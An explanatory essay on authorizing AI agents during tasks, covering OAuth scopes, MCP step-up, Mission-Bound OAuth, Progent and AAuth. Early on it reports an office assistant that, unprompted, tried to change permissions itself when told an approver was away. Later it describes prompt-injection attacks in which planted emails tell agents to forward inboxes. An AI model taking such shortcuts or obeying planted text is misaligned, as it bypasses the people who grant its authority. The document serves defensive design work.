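# Progressive authorization, conditional subdelegation and behaviour-triggered revocation for AI agents

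## Why an agent's permissions go out of date during a task

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out by calling software tools and online services. Authorizing an agent means deciding which effects it may cause, including which records it may read, whom it may write to and how much it may spend. The permitted effects make up its authority. Authority differs from ability, since an agent can often reach a service that nobody has given it permission to use. A person or organisation confers authority through a grant, which is a single act with stated conditions. The difficulty with agents is largely that the grant usually comes before the agent finds out what the task needs.

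In *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* (Biometric Update, November 2026), Vivek Vuppala, who builds enterprise AI products, describes a small example from his team's testing of an office assistant whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried the permission endpoint, the address used to change who can see what in the application. Nobody had told it to do this, and it was not under attack. Vuppala does not name the company or make clear whether the call went through, so the episode is better evidence of what an agent will try than of how well a defence worked.

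His proposed design follows a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks for permission to view a dashboard. Once she confirms, the workflow records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one action allowed, submitting a single request. That authority expires if unused. When Emily adds that the owner is away, the agent tries the same shortcut, and the application refuses because it identifies the caller as the agent. A separate service holds the credential that can change access and never exposes it to the agent. Emily's sign-in and confirmation are genuine, but neither is the approval that the change requires.

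### Tokens, scopes and enforcement points

Much of the internet handles grants through a framework called OAuth 2.0, which *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the de facto standard for delegated authorization. (The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months and is not itself a standard.) Suppose a user wants an application to read her calendar without learning her password. The application sends her to an authorization server, which shows her a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as "calendar.read". If she accepts, the server issues an access token that carries those scopes, and the application attaches the token to each call it makes to the calendar service. The service answers a call only if the token is valid and its scopes cover that call.

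The enforcement point is the component that checks an action and can block it before it takes effect. In the calendar example, it sits inside the calendar service. It does not have to make the decision itself. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, an editor's draft by Bucci from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, separates the "decision point", which determines whether policy permits an action, from the enforcement point, which acts on that decision. When a system merges the two, investigators cannot tell an authorized action from one that bypassed the decision.

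A standard scope either grants a service permission to act or withholds it. Chen and colleagues point out that it cannot express limits such as "no more than 100 papers per hour" or "only at 7 a.m. on weekdays". Details of the user's decision can also be lost by the time a token is issued. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), an unreviewed survey, gives the example of a user who permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The written policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that carries only a general permission to send mail. Because the mail service sees only that credential, it will accept a message to Bob, even though every component is working correctly.

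Such arrangements have to meet two of the eight rules for building protection mechanisms that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Least privilege requires every program and every user to work with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs, chiefly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation requires a check of every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because a change in authority makes the remembered result wrong until something updates it. Access tokens have this problem because they are, in effect, remembered results.

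Agents make both principles harder to apply. Least privilege presupposes that somebody knows what the job needs, and with an agent this depends on which plan it picks. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of preparing a report. One processes approved records locally, while the other retrieves a broader dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the more intrusive plan may be indispensable to that plan, and yet the task does not require them. They therefore put the permission question inside the planning problem. Let *g* be the goal, *q* the quality the user will accept, and Π<sub>q</sub>(*g*) the set of plans that reach the goal at that quality. The agent should look for a plan π in that set such that

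A(π) ⊆ G,

where A(π) stands for the permissions the plan requires and G for the permissions available under the current grant. If the search turns up nothing, the agent can propose a limited change to the grant, negotiate a reduced result or ask for clarification. The formula is simple, but it separates an agent that needs more authority from one that has merely chosen a greedy plan.

Complete mediation is difficult for a different reason. One call by an agent may trigger effects in several tools, other agents and outside services, and a check on the first call does not cover all of them.

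### Three reasons a grant goes stale

A single permission decision at the start of a task can fail because the task changes as it runs. Zhou and Zhang identify three reasons for this change. They argue from worked examples and do not measure how often each problem arises in deployed systems.

The first reason is that the plan is incomplete when the user grants authority. Chen and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who on a Monday asks her assistant to plan a picnic for Saturday. The assistant reads her calendar, checks the weather and searches for parks. On Tuesday afternoon, with a park in mind, it discovers that it needs permission to book a place and to write to the calendar. Alice could not have named that park on Monday because the assistant had not yet found it. Similarly, a health assistant may choose some of its sub-agents only after intermediate results show which further capabilities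 it needs. A useful first grant has to allow for such discoveries and still limit what may follow from them.

The second problem is that information the agent finds during a task can legitimately influence its actions without authorizing anything. Suppose the grant allows an agent to send a report to the company's contact at a partner firm. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, which settles a choice the grant left open. A retrieved document then asks the agent to copy in Bob. Both pieces of text are relevant to the task and both enter the language model's input, but copying in Bob would add a recipient. Only an approver, meaning the person, written policy or other model that decides requests for authority, can allow that. Zhou and Zhang add that restricting the form of an answer does not help. A source that can only answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is ready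 for release conveys almost no information, but its answer can still cause the agent to send confidential data outside the company.

The office assistant made this mistake. The owner really was absent, which was a good reason to look for another route, such as a backup approver, but the assistant treated the absence as permission. Agents should still use what they learn during a task, and a user can authorize them in advance to adapt to it. For instance, a user might let an agent follow instructions from a manager's task list within a fixed set of actions. The permission then comes from the user, and the list only specifies which of the allowed actions to take.

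Thirdly, work can continue after the circumstances in which it was approved have changed. A message may sit in a queue while its recipient leaves the partner firm. A sub-agent may carry on after the agent that delegated to it has changed its plan. Bucci uses the term "ghost execution" for valid credentials that still authorize actions after their purpose has ended. The token passes every check, and no enforcement point has a record that the job is over. Security engineers know the general pattern as a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw, in which something changes between the check and the act that relies on it. Vuppala's design in Biometric Update deals with one such gap by checking again. When the approver signs off on Emily's request, the service confirms that she is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. If she has moved to another account in the meantime,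 the workflow pauses.

Timeouts make delayed work even harder to manage. Suppose an agent with permission to buy one item places an order and receives no reply. If the order went through, a second attempt buys a second item. Revocation, which means withdrawing authority before it expires, blocks the second attempt but does not show whether the first succeeded. Ordinary software handles this by putting the same identifier on every attempt, so that the seller can recognise a repeat. Zhou and Zhang doubt that this fully works for agents, because after a timeout an agent may make a new plan, split the order or switch to another tool, and the new attempt no longer has the old identifier.

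The problem is much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder asked what should happen when an owner revokes a user's access to a file that the user has open. Letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting access at once may badly disrupt the work. In the early 2000s Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu built a general model for such questions, called usage control (UCON). A conventional system decides whether to allow access once, before access begins, while a UCON system can also keep checking during access and end it when it is no longer allowed. The decision may depend on attributes of the user and the object, on obligations (acts the user has to perform, such as keeping an advertisement on the screen) and on conditions such as the time of day. Use can also change the attributes. For example, a prepaid balance falls as the customer uses the service, and the system ends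 the session when the balance reaches zero. An agent's budget works in much the same way. However, agents also often need more authority during use, and that authority has to come from a source other than the agent's own reasoning.

### Broad grants, narrow grants and repeated confirmation

One response to these problems is to make the first grant broad. The agent then rarely stops, but it holds a great deal of authority that the task may never need. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that agents working from high-level instructions can try many paths to a goal and may use unexpected tools or data, or even delete entire datasets or codebases. Long-lived tokens add to the risk, since anyone who obtains an ordinary bearer token can use it.

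A narrow grant limits the damage an agent can do, but it often stops the work, as when Alice's assistant cannot book the park. Bucci argues that forbidding agents to pass on any authority also pushes people towards sharing credentials, which leaves every helper with more power than its sub-task requires. According to NIST, even an agent with strictly limited authorization may exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential, so the enforcement points matter as much as the wording of the grant.

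The remaining option is to ask a person each time the agent needs a new permission. In principle the approver then sees current facts, but in practice the request may arrive without its context. By Tuesday afternoon Alice sees only a prompt that lists two scopes, with no mention of Monday's instruction, and Chen and colleagues observe that she could hardly tell it from a phishing attempt. She would like to know which park the assistant chose and whether there is a fee, but the standard screen offers her "grant" or "deny". Frequent requests also cause what NIST calls consent fatigue, which it compares to attacks in which criminals send login prompts until the victim taps "approve". NIST's post draws on public comments and conversations with practitioners; experiments on how people answer permission prompts are also relevant to how serious the problem is. Bucci argues that the rational response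 to constant interruption is to grant broad authority. If so, repeated confirmation tends to lead back to the broad grant it was supposed to replace.

None of the three is satisfactory alone, and the more promising proposals combine them over time. Zhou and Zhang suggest staged authorization. The user first authorizes limited exploration, because choosing a plan may require less access than executing it. The agent uses what it learns to look for an adequate plan within its current permissions, and requests any expansion separately. Zhou and Zhang would also let one approval cover several related calls while its conditions still hold, so that the approver could focus on real changes in authority. NIST's design tenets of October 2026 similarly call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, with human involvement when the stakes rise, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10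 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet.

### A purchasing agent with $5,000

These pressures can occur together in one task. Suppose a manager asks a purchasing agent to buy 200 sensors for no more than $5,000, including shipping. The $5,000 limit is part of the ceiling, the most authority the agent can ever hold under this grant. Its active authority, the part it may use now, covers only looking up public prices, asking one approved supplier for a quote and placing an order there. That supplier quotes $26 a sensor, or $5,200 in total, which is over the limit. The agent finds a second supplier with a list price of $24 and negotiates it down to $22. The sensors would then cost $4,400, leaving $600 for delivery, which the agent plans to arrange by hiring another company's shipping agent.

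All of this fits within $5,000, but the agent has no active authority to order from the second supplier or to hire anyone. Both steps require widening, which is an addition to the agent's authority during the task. The second supplier's website may describe the firm as fully certified. An approver can use that claim as evidence, but it does not replace the approver's decision. The $22 offer may also expire before the agent places the order. If the price returns to $24, it is unclear whether an approval based on $22 still applies.

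When the purchasing agent hires the shipping agent, it subdelegates part of its authority, adding restrictions so that the shipping agent can do no more than the purchasing agent can. If it gives the shipping agent a copy of its own $5,000 spending limit, they can spend $10,000 between them while each stays within its limit. If the manager cancels the purchase after the shipping agent has booked a lorry, narrowing the purchasing agent's authority will not by itself cancel the booking.

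Long before a lorry is involved, though, the agent has an offer from a supplier it isn't permitted to buy from, and the obvious step is to stop and ask for permission.

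## Asking for a new approval: MCP step-up and OAuth Missions

When the purchasing agent tries to order from the second supplier, an enforcement point has to refuse the order, and the agent has to learn what permission it lacks. Many agents reach their tools through MCP, an open protocol that gives tools a common interface. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), last revised on 28 July 2026, sets out MCP's rules on permissions and includes a procedure for this situation called "step-up authorization".

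### How a client asks for more scopes

In MCP, a server offers tools and a client, part of the agent's software, calls them. Authorization is optional, and its rules apply to servers that clients reach over HTTP. A protected server accepts OAuth access tokens, so most of the procedure is standard OAuth applied to tools.

Suppose an agent's client makes its first call to a file server without a token. The server returns status code 401, which means authorization is required, and points the client to the authorization server. It should also name the scope the call needs, here "files:read". The client opens a browser, the user approves, and the authorization server issues a token with that scope for that file server. The client should request only the scopes it needs now and request more later.

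An hour later the agent tries to save a file. The token is valid but does not cover writing, so the server returns a 403 ("forbidden") with the error "insufficient_scope" and the required scope, "files:write". If an operation needs several scopes, the server should name them all at once so that the user doesn't have to approve a single action several times.

The client then works out what to request. If S is the set of scopes it has requested so far and C is the set in the refusal, it asks for

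S ∪ C,

which in this case means both reading and writing. The server does not have to list scopes the client already holds, and a new token for "files:write" alone would leave the agent able to save files but not open them. The client takes the larger set back to the authorization server and, once the user approves, repeats the original call. After a few failures it should treat the refusal as permanent. It should also keep track of its attempts, so that it does not keep sending the user to the same screen. A client that acts on its own behalf may simply give up at the first refusal.

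This formula only adds scopes. No step in the flow removes "files:write" after the agent has saved its file, and each later request includes all the scopes accumulated so far. Read literally, the union also starts from the scopes the client requested rather than those the user granted, so a scope the user turned down can reappear on the next consent screen.

Software has lagged behind the rules. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, from the API software company WunderGraph, describes running the protocol's official example client against a server with a separate scope for each tool. The company's engineers had assumed that step-up was a solved problem, but found that it was not solved yet.

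A different gap appears when the token already covers the call. WorkOS, which sells login and authorization software, gives the example of an agent that calls a tool named "delete_production_database" three hours after the user granted it "admin:write". The scope is sufficient, so the call goes ahead. The server has no standard way to require a person to confirm it first, because MCP's step-up adds scopes and does not check whether anyone is still present.

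The most important thing missing from the MCP step-up flow is a field in which the client can tell the authorization server what task the user gave the agent. A refusal names the missing scopes and may add a short explanation, such as that the operation requires permission to write files. A particular product might show the user more, but Alice, the user in Chen and colleagues' example, could not count on that when faced with two unexplained scopes. She would also have trouble withdrawing all the access her assistant had obtained for the picnic, because no record connects the tokens.

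Two other proposals aim to make OAuth requests more gradual, though neither records the task that the access is for. *OAuth 2.0 Incremental Authorization* (Denniss, 2020) would let an application add scopes step by step, because requesting every scope it might need at once gives it too much authority and makes for a poor consent screen. In *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Scope* (Parecki, 2026), the user instead approves a broad set of scopes once, but the first access token carries only some of them. When the client needs more of the approved scopes, it gets a new access token using a refresh token, a longer-lived credential. The user avoids a second approval only if the scopes were in the original set.

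### From a stated task to a Mission

McGuinness (2026) points out in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* that an OAuth system can confirm that every token is valid and every request is in scope without any component checking whether the agent is still pursuing the task the user approved. He proposes a Mission, a lasting record of one approved task, which the authorization server keeps and uses to derive every token for that task.

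The proposal is at an early stage. It is an Internet-Draft dated 6 July 2026, and it expires on 7 January 2027 unless McGuinness renews it. He lists his affiliation as independent and is aiming for the standards track of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. The draft's file name begins with "draft-mcguinness", which marks it as an individual submission. Drafts adopted by the IETF's OAuth working group, such as Denniss's, have names beginning with "draft-ietf-oauth". The acknowledgements list earlier specifications but no reviewers, so they don't show how the working group regards the proposal. In the last part of his four-part blog series, *Mission-Bound OAuth*, McGuinness himself questions whether Missions belong in OAuth at all.

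The draft is meant to complement *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of OpenAI and Okta. That document describes how existing standards can establish which agent is calling and for which user. According to McGuinness, it doesn't specify how a task turns into permissions, which his draft tries to do.

In his running example, a user asks an agent to reconcile her company's third-quarter invoices and post adjustments under $500. The client first writes a Mission Intent, a structured description of the task. It must contain the goal in plain language, the addresses of the services involved and a time after which the server will issue no more tokens. It may also contain limits, signs that the job is complete and a concrete proposal for the agent's authority. The client sends the Intent directly to the authorization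 server rather than through the user's browser, where tampering is easier. The server must still treat it as an untrusted proposal. A language model may well have written it from a sentence the user typed, which the earlier *Mission-Bound OAuth Profile* allows as long as the model only proposes the task and never issues authority.

The server derives an Authority Set from the Intent. This is a list of entries that each name a resource, the actions allowed on it and any constraints. The invoice task needs two entries, one that lets the agent read invoices issued between 1 July and 30 September and another that lets it write journal entries of up to $500 each. The server's policy governs this step, so two servers may derive different authority from the same Intent. McGuinness prefers that the server narrow a proposal from the client, because the same Intent and policy version must then always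 give the same result. A server may instead generate the entries from free text, with or without a model's help. The results then can't be guaranteed to repeat, and the server should keep its inputs so that someone can review the derivation later.

The approver has to see the Authority Set as well as the goal, because the two could differ. For instance, "Reconcile Q3 invoices" could appear above an entry that allows the agent to make payments. The screen must also visibly separate the client's wording from the authority that the server derived, so that the approver doesn't mistake a cleverly written goal for a limit. This approval is the grant, and the Authority Set is the most it allows. A token may carry less, such as permission only to read invoices. If the agent later needs to write a journal entry, it can get another token without a new approval, because the approver has already accepted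 the Authority Set entry that allows this.

At the moment of approval, the server computes two hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. For an object *v* of type *t*, approved at authorization server *s*, the hash is

h = SHA-256(canon(*s*, *t*, *v*)),

where canon writes the three items in a single standard format and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. The intent hash takes the approved Intent as *v*, and the authority hash takes the Authority Set. Including the type prevents anyone from passing off one hash as the other, and including the server prevents anyone from transplanting an approval to a different server.

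McGuinness uses two hashes because the task and the authority are often sent separately. A service that enforces the authority may never see the task, while an auditor may want to check that nobody changed the task after it was approved. Neither hash can prove that the approver understood the screen or that the screen was accurate. If faulty software displayed a narrower task than the one the server recorded, both hashes would still match. An optional companion document adds a hash of the information prepared for the approver, but that hash doesn't record what her screen actually displayed.

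The server stores the Intent, the Authority Set and both hashes in the Mission record, along with the identities of the approver, the user and the agent, and the policy version. After approval, only the Mission's state can change. The Mission stays active until it expires or somebody revokes it. Each time the agent requests a token, renews one or obtains one for a sub-agent, the server checks that the Mission is still active and refuses if it is not. The server checks the state and issues the token in a single operation, so a revocation cannot happen between the two steps. The Intent can also cap how many times the server issues tokens, and the invoice example sets this cap at 200.

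Revoking a Mission therefore stops new tokens immediately, but existing ones work until they expire. Tokens in the example last 300 seconds, so if the user revokes the Mission ten seconds after the server issues one, the agent can use it for another 290 seconds. A service can remove most of this delay by checking the token with the authorization server on every call, but McGuinness makes that check optional and leaves status signals between systems to companion documents.

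### What a Mission can limit

Every token has to stay inside the approved set, and the subset rule defines what that means. Let B be an entry in the Authority Set and A the entry that the agent wants in a token. Write R for an entry's resources, X for its actions and K for its constraints. The server accepts A only if

R<sub>A</sub> ⊆ R<sub>B</sub>, X<sub>A</sub> ⊆ X<sub>B</sub>, and, for every constraint *k* in K<sub>B</sub>, A also contains *k* with a value no broader than B's.

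McGuinness treats a missing constraint as the broadest possible value, so an agent may add or tighten constraints but not drop them. If the approved entry limits each journal entry to $500 and the requested entry sets no limit, the request fails. A careless implementation would probably get this wrong by comparing only the constraints that appear in both entries, which would let the request through.

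Two servers can apply this rule consistently only if they agree on what each constraint means. McGuinness's draft defines a small shared vocabulary for constraints. A blog post from a month earlier, *Mission-Bound OAuth Extensions* (2026), has a different list of constraints.

| Constraint | What it limits | Defined in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| max_amount | The value of each single action, in one currency | McGuinness |
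| resource_issued_after, resource_issued_before | The issue date of the records the agent may act on | McGuinness |
| tenant | The customer organisation whose records the agent may use | McGuinness |
| recipient_domain | The internet domain to which the agent may send things | McGuinness |
| max_budget | Total spending under the Mission | *Mission-Bound OAuth Extensions* |
| max_calls | The number of calls or token issues of a given kind | *Mission-Bound OAuth Extensions* |
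| max_duration | The time over which the agent may take consequential actions | *Mission-Bound OAuth Extensions* |
| assurance_level | How strongly the approver and each agent must prove their identity | *Mission-Bound OAuth Extensions* |
| risk_tier | The risk class, which can trigger stricter checks | *Mission-Bound OAuth Extensions* |
| geo_bounds | The regions in which the agent may act | *Mission-Bound OAuth Extensions* |
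| data_classification | The sensitivity of the data the agent may use | *Mission-Bound OAuth Extensions* |

A service can check any of the draft's constraints by looking at a single action, but a total budget depends on what the agent has already spent, so some component has to keep count. McGuinness wanted every limit in the draft to have a named enforcer, so he moved cumulative limits to an experimental companion document on metering.

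With a max_amount of $5,000, the purchasing agent could place one $5,000 order and then another. Enforcing the manager's instruction requires max_budget and some way to reserve and charge the money.

Even a well-chosen limit has no effect unless a service enforces it. A service that supports Missions must refuse a call if it cannot enforce one of the constraints. An older service that reads only scopes will let the call through, much as Zhou and Zhang's mail service would accept the message to Bob. So McGuinness wants the approval screen to show which limits the system will enforce.

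This weakness could last for some time. *Mission-Bound OAuth Extensions* describes a gradual migration in which the authorization server at first only records Missions, while every service still relies on ordinary scopes. In the next stage, the server stops renewing tokens when a Mission ends. Services start enforcing the detailed entries only later, each on its own schedule. An organisation could therefore be recording and revoking Missions well before most of its constraints take effect.

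A Mission also gives only partial protection against drift, which occurs when an agent's behaviour departs from the task or conditions it was authorized for. Under the heading "Mission Drift", McGuinness rightly argues that an agent cannot escalate by collecting more tokens, since each one is a subset of the approved authority and the server issues none after the Mission ends. But an agent can abandon its task without exceeding its authority. For example, it might read all the third-quarter invoices to compile a customer list, and every call would be allowed. A Mission's entries also cannot express a rule such as "may read secrets, may write documents, but not write secrets into documents". McGuinness acknowledges these limits and leaves a separate runtime layer to check individual actions. He writes that even this layer would not fully stop a compromised agent from leaking data.

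### Widening through a successor Mission

The purchasing agent's Mission might contain an entry that lets it request quotes and place orders at the first supplier's ordering service, with a limit of $5,000. A $4,400 order at the second supplier's service involves the same actions and is within the limit, but that service has a different address, so it is not in the approved set of resources. The authorization server will not issue a token for that service, even though the price is better, because a request has to satisfy every part of the subset rule.

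McGuinness rules out widening a Mission without the approver's consent. A longer duration, another actor or a looser constraint needs a fresh approval, just as a new supplier does, mainly because the user's approval is supposed to bound everything the agent does for the task. The rule also limits the damage from prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the agent will read. If an agent could widen its Mission by giving a good enough reason, a malicious web page could supply that reason. With a fixed Authority Set, neither that page nor the second supplier's claim to be certified can change what the agent may do.

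Another reason not to edit a Mission in place is that each token carries the authority hash, which the edited authority set would no longer match.

Mission Expansion therefore leaves the old record alone and creates a new one. The agent proposes a Mission that includes the second supplier, and the server shows the enlarged Authority Set to the manager. If she accepts, the server creates a successor Mission. In the *Mission-Bound OAuth Profile*, the successor has a "supersedes" field that points to the original, so an auditor can see what the manager approved at the start and what she added later. The July draft leaves the procedure to a companion document but mentions "superseded" as a state that document might define. Only an active Mission can yield tokens, so a superseded one would yield no more, although its existing tokens would remain valid until they expired.

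If the second supplier's price returns from $22 to $24 after the manager has approved the successor, the agent may still be able to buy the sensors. The services enforce the Authority Set, not her reasons for accepting it. If the new entry allows orders of up to $5,000, the agent may pay $4,800, even if she agreed only because of the lower price. To make her approval depend on the offer, she would need an entry with a limit of $4,400.

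Before the manager can approve anything, her authorization server has to describe the agent's proposed authority at a supplier it may know nothing about. *Open-World OAuth Still Needs Mission Shaping* describes the harder problem that remains once the basic protocols work, which is how an agent turns an approved task into suitably limited requests for unfamiliar tools. *Mission-Bound OAuth Extensions* offers a partial solution, in which the manager's server sends the proposed entries to the supplier's authorization server. That server can narrow them to operations that exist, add a constraint the manager's server could not have known about, or refuse them. The manager then sees the corrected version. But the exchange requires the supplier's cooperation, and according to the post it will probably be most useful where one organisation runs both servers or a whole industry agrees on the procedure.

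Simultaneous requests are more complicated. An agent may pass authority to sub-agents if the approved entry allows it, and several of them may run into the limits of the same Mission at about the same time. Call the original Mission M<sub>0</sub>. One sub-agent asks to add the second supplier, *a*, while another asks to add a shipping company, *b*. If the server handled the requests independently, it could create two successors,

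M<sub>0</sub> ∪ {*a*} and M<sub>0</sub> ∪ {*b*}.

Both would count as replacements for the original, and neither would allow the agents to both buy and ship the sensors. *Mission-Bound OAuth Extensions* prevents this with a lock that holds back new expansion requests while one awaits approval. The server first creates M<sub>1</sub> = M<sub>0</sub> ∪ {*a*}. It then revises the shipping request to build on M<sub>1</sub> and asks the approver to accept M<sub>2</sub> = M<sub>1</sub> ∪ {*b*}. An organisation may combine the two requests, as long as the approver sees the combined authority.

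If both sub-agents ask for exactly the same addition, the server merges their requests and gives both the answer. This should reduce the repeated prompts that cause consent fatigue. If the requests contradict each other, for example if one would restrict a resource to the United States and the other to the European Union, the server rejects the later request and identifies the one it conflicts with. The sub-agent whose request was rejected can revise it or wait.

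These rules do not clearly cover requests that overlap without matching. Suppose both sub-agents ask for the second supplier, one with a limit of $4,400 and the other $4,800. The proposals are not identical, but they concern the same resource and do not rule each other out. The companion document to the July draft may deal with such cases differently, since the blog post is older.

### Does asking stop the agent?

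One objection to requiring a new approval is that it halts the agent at the point where autonomy would be most useful. *Mission-Bound OAuth Extensions* accepts that the request halts and calls this "a feature of the design, not a flaw", because enlarging what a user approved requires an approver's decision. It offers two replies to the concern about lost time.

One reply is that only the expansion has to wait, so sub-agents may carry on under the existing Mission while the approver considers the request. The purchasing agent could go on comparing public prices and ask the first supplier for a better quote. But it could not place the order with the second supplier, and the $22 offer might expire while the manager was on a flight. None of the reconciliation rules sets a deadline for the approver, and by default the shipping request waits behind the supplier request, so one slow decision can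 delay both. Carrying on under the existing Mission works well for a large task with many independent parts, but helps much less when the rest of the task depends on the missing permission.

How often the agent has to stop depends on how the organisation writes the Mission. For open-ended tasks, McGuinness recommends constraints that apply to every object the agent might meet, rather than a list of objects. An entry can also cover a web address and everything beneath it. If the company bought all its parts through one procurement platform, and every supplier had an address under the platform's, a single entry could cover both suppliers and the agent would not need to ask about the second. If each supplier ran its own service, the Mission would have to list them separately, and the agent would stop at each new one. The broader entry reduces interruptions, but it also lets the agent order from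 suppliers the manager has never considered.

The approver also does not have to be a person. *Mission-Bound OAuth Extensions* allows the decision to come from a user, an administrator, a risk engine or a policy. The company could have a rule that accepts any supplier on the finance department's list for orders of up to $5,000. A program could apply that rule almost instantly.

The July draft accommodates automatic approval less easily. Its abstract describes a Mission as "human-approved", and its approval procedure requires the server to authenticate the approver and show the authority in terms a person can understand. McGuinness does mention "headless" approval that traces back to a standing policy, but he leaves the record of that policy to other systems. An auditor examining the successor Mission would find the name of one accountable approver but might have to look elsewhere for the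 rule under which it was approved. The draft also requires a minimum strength of authentication for high-risk authority. Its examples of high risk include commitments to outside parties, so an order for $4,400 of sensors could well qualify.

A rule for approved suppliers would also need a way to detect requests that its writer didn't intend it to cover. For example, the second supplier might be on the finance department's list, but the delivery address on the order might have come from an email that nobody at the company wrote.

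## Letting a rule or another model approve: Progent, AAuth and Claude Code's auto mode

If the manager's original request gives a delivery address, a program can detect that the address in the email is different without interpreting the email. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses such comparisons to decide which changes to an agent's authority need approval. The comparison doesn't determine whether a change is a good idea, and other designs leave that judgement to a language model.

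### Checking each call against a written policy

Progent is a layer of software between an agent and its tools. It holds a policy, which is a list of rules. Each rule names one tool, allows or forbids calls to it under certain conditions, and specifies what the agent gets back if Progent blocks the call. For example, this rule lets an agent send Slack messages only to the user's own account, "alice":

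`allow send_slack_msg when { to = "alice" }, fallback return "Not allowed. Try other tools or arguments."`

The message may contain anything, but Progent blocks every call that matches no rule, including a message to anyone else. If one rule allows a call and another forbids it, Progent blocks the call. This check uses no language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

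A language model writes the policy, however. It drafts the first version from the user's request, before the agent has retrieved anything, and proposes changes as results come in. In the preprint's running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The first policy lets the agent only search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack, so the model proposes adding tools that read email, look up the user's Slack name and send Slack messages. Once the agent has found the name, the model proposes the rule above. The agent then reads an attacker's email, which contains a request to forward the inbox to an outside address.

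Progent handles each proposal according to whether it would add to the agent's authority. Write A(P) for the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. To classify a change, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that P′ would allow and P would not, and if no such call exists, the change is a narrowing. In the example, adding the three tools needs approval, while limiting the Slack recipient does not. If the attacker's email fooled the model into proposing a rule for forwarding mail, that would need approval too.

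Suppose the purchasing agent's policy allows orders of up to $5,000 from the first supplier. Lowering the limit to $4,400 would narrow the policy. Replacing the rule with one that allows orders of up to $4,400 from the second supplier would expand the policy despite the lower limit, because the old policy blocks those orders.

The solver can establish that a change would expand the agent's authority, but it can't judge whether to allow it. The requests to use Slack and to forward the inbox both came from text the agent had retrieved, and an approver has to tell them apart. An organisation can set Progent to refuse all expansions, accept all of them, accept those for particular tools, or ask a person.

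Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, with malicious instructions planted in the data that tools return. ASB has ten scenarios and five attack templates. With GPT-4o both running the agent and writing its policies, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.0% of the time with Progent and 39.9% without it. On ASB, they succeeded 3.9% of the time with Progent and 70.3% without it. The preprint says the agent's completion of users' tasks was maintained on both, but plots the rates in charts without giving percentages in the text. When other models ran the agent, Progent reduced completion of ordinary tasks marginally at most and improved completion under attack.

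The tests behind these results accepted every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore had no effect on them, and the low attack rates mostly reflect how tightly GPT-4o wrote the policies. Even the first policy, left unchanged for the whole task, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Refusing all expansions was somewhat safer than accepting all of them. Human review reduced attack success to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject malicious addresses and never allow unrestricted money transfers.

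Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, but the test policies already allowed all non-sensitive read-only tools, so the agent rarely had to ask before looking something up. An agent that must find its services on the open internet might need approval more often. The test also left out two attacks that steer a travel agent towards one legitimate hotel over another, because Progent doesn't try to stop attacks that stay within the allowed actions. This leaves a gap for a purchasing agent, since an approved supplier could still mislead it into a bad deal.

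*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results could lead the update mechanism to relax those policies. The approval step addresses the second objection only if the approver refuses the expansions that should be refused.

### Sending the request to a person server

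A policy that lists approved suppliers provides no basis for deciding on a request to use a supplier that nobody at the company has heard of. In *AAuth Protocol* (2026), Hardt proposes sending such requests to an approver who knows what the agent is trying to achieve. AAuth is an Internet-Draft that expires on 7 February 2027 and doesn't yet name a working group. The blog post *mission architecture on aauth* describes AAuth as a fresh start and OAuth Missions as an extension of existing systems, and warns that either proposal may change materially.

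Under AAuth, each agent has its own cryptographic key and signs every request. A person server decides which requests to approve on the user's behalf. The agent can propose a mission, which is a natural-language description of what it intends to do. Once the mission is approved, the person server evaluates later requests against it and a log of what the agent has done. *aauth now has a mission layer* lists the parts that make this possible, including a request header that identifies the mission and separate addresses at the person server for permissions, audit records and questions to the user.

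For the purchasing agent, a request to the second supplier would go roughly as follows:

1. The agent sends a signed request to the supplier's ordering service. The supplier has never dealt with this agent, but it can look up the agent's published key and verify the signature.
2. The supplier replies that it needs authorization. It includes a resource token, a signed statement of the access it requires, addressed to the manager's person server.
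3. The agent passes the resource token to the person server.
4. The person server considers the request in light of the mission, the log and the company's policy. It may put the question to the manager or to an AI, along with the agent's justification. If the manager is deciding, she can ask questions, and the agent can explain or change its request.
5. If the answer is yes, the person server issues an auth token that identifies the user and confirms consent to the requested access.
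6. The agent repeats its request with the auth token, and the supplier checks it and applies its own rules before accepting the order.

If the supplier runs its own access server, the person server forwards the resource token to it. The access server may ask for payment or more information before it issues the auth token. Auth tokens expire, so each renewal gives everyone involved another chance to refuse.

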